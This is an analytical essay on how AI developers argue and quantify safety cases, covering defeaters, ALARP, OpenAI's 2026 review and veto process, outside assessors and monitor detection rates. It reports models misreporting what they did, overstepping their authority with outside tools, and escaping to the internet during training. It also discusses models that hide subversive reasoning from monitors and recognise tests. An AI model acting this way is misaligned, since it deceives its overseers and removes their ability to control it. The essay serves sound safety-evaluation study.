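To make the numbers less dependent on one person's judgement, they propose a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them after seeing each other's answers. Their version replaces the experts with language models. Other people can repeat this process and read the models' reasoning, which is harder with human experts. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and models trained on similar texts may all make the same mistake.

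### The case for arguments and counter-evidence

According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby are cautious about numerical estimates of how far evidence supports a claim, because the estimates are subjective and the usual methods of combining them give very low results. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore use them mainly for less critical systems. This limits their value for frontier AI, where the risks developers most want to quantify are the most serious ones.

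Assurance 2.0 relies mainly on finding and answering "defeaters", which are specific reasons why part of the argument might be wrong, rather than on an overall probability. For the invented agent, one defeater is that the simulated database may reject a deletion command that a real database would accept. The company investigates by running the command on both. If the doubt is justified, the company has to change the argument or the system. Reviewers treat the affected claim, and every claim that relies on it, as unsupported until someone refutes the defeater or accepts it as a remaining risk.

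Barrett and colleagues want people outside the company to join this search, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They also suggest that the company start with doubts that are likely to be justified, are easy to check, or would require major changes. For example, the company should test one deletion command before running a million simulated tasks, because the test takes minutes and a bad result could invalidate those tasks.

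This process doesn't produce a failure rate. Refuting 50 defeaters improves a company's argument, but nobody knows how many defeaters the company failed to think of. Barrett and colleagues describe a related difficulty in the cyberattack example, where the developer relies on monitoring after release because it can't predict new kinds of attack. But the monitoring might miss an attack for the same reason, and the developer can't easily estimate that risk without knowing what the attack would be. They suggest relying more on resilience, meaning the ability to limit the damage and recover.

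Feakins and colleagues accept qualitative arguments as an established part of safety engineering and expect many of its quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. They note that if a release has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, multiplying probability by severity gives a seemingly infinite risk, which doesn't help with the decision. They recommend the British rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the person responsible keeps reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

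The rule helps a company decide whether to add another safeguard. It is less useful for deciding whether to release the system, because a risk can be as low as the company can practicably make it and still be too high. People also need at least a rough idea of how large a risk is to judge whether the cost of reducing it is disproportionate.

The two sides disagree mostly about numbers that express confidence in a whole argument. Bloomfield and Rushby accept probabilities about the system itself, such as the limit of one destructive action a year, if the safety case states them as claims and argues for them. A statement that the entire safety case is 87% likely to be right expresses confidence in the argument instead. Barrett and colleagues compare such a figure to the success rate of a weather forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20. No developer has a comparable record of safety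 cases, so nobody can check the 87%. It may still help the company decide which doubts to investigate first, but the company shouldn't base a release decision on it.

### What OpenAI requires of a safety case

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in its September 2026 guidelines for training. It acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required researchers to link every research job that runs a model as an agent to an approved safety case.

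The guidelines contain a version of the search for defeaters. According to 卜's Chinese-language report on them, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report with an independent view of the risk, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, the company must start a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

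Many of these requirements are about the company's conduct. An auditor can check whether anyone wrote the dissent report and whether a run stopped when staff failed to answer an urgent alert. Requirements about how well the safeguards work are harder to check. OpenAI wants monitors with "high recall", meaning they catch most misaligned actions of known kinds, but the phrase doesn't specify a detection rate. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also recommends specific limits on how often a model recognises tests, beyond which training would stop. A numerical limit would be easy to check, although models can recognise a test without saying so.

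Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two incidents that are part of the evidence for the monitors: a replay of the Hugging Face attack and a live escape to the internet in September. The monitors detected both, which shows that they can catch such events. But even if the incidents had been random samples, two detections out of two would show only that the detection rate is at least about 22%, at 95% confidence.

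Outside assessors will test other parts of the argument. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims that Apollo Research will examine over four months at the company:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

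One confirmed attempt would refute the third claim, but finding none supports it only to the extent that Apollo could have noticed an attempt, which depends on the fourth claim. If a model could hide the reasoning behind subversion, the evidence for the second and third claims would also be weaker. Because the four claims aren't independent, Apollo's result on detectability will matter more than the others. None of the four claims includes a rate.

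According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Apollo plans to publish both its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. Zvi welcomes the assessments but argues they fall short of Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

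### Numbers for mild faults and words for severe ones

Developers' 2026 documents contain claims of several strengths, sometimes about the same model:

| Claim | Form | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5's severity 3 misbehaviour occurs in 0.01% of cases | Rate estimate | Replayed coding tasks | Internal use |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra is worse than GPT-6 Astra at honesty and at staying within its authority | Trend claim | Alignment tests | Internal testing |
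| OpenAI: its combined protections are "sufficient" | Verbal grade | Evaluations of models and safeguards | The model's capabilities, access and stage of development |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview was dishonest about getting around obstacles in fewer than two completions per million | Observed rate | Monitoring | Cases that the monitoring found |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview's overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Verbal grade and trend claim | Prior belief, audits and internal use | Monitoring and security |

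The companies give numbers for misbehaviour they have observed, most of it fairly mild, but they use words for the likelihood of severe harm, which matters most to the release decision. For example, Google DeepMind calls severe harm from two Gemini 4 models "highly unlikely".

The trend claim about GPT-6.1 Astra was enough to stop its release. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI could decide that the new model was a step backwards without knowing how often customers would encounter these faults.

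The companies' release standards also use terms without a defined rate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, although it prioritizes measurable risks. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), asked the company to explain how it had reduced risks to "acceptable levels". OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

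OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the one in the company's Preparedness Framework. A safety case that calls catastrophic risk low therefore has to state which definition it uses.

A verbal grade of risk, such as "very low", is difficult to refute after release. A system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still most likely go a year without one, and the developer could take that as support for the grade. An AI developer could give its grades numerical meanings, as the UN climate panel does, such as by defining "very low" as less than one chance in 10,000 a year. Reviewers would then know what the developer had to show and could reject evidence that was far too weak, though the definition wouldn't make the estimate accurate.

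OpenAI's latest proposal uses a different kind of threshold. On 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Before building a more powerful system, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, starting with reliable monitoring. The proposed measures include perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

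Developers can measure perplexity directly, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But two companies could agree on a model's perplexity and still disagree about whether its monitoring was reliable enough. To settle that, the standard would also need a minimum detection rate and a required level of confidence that the monitoring meets it.
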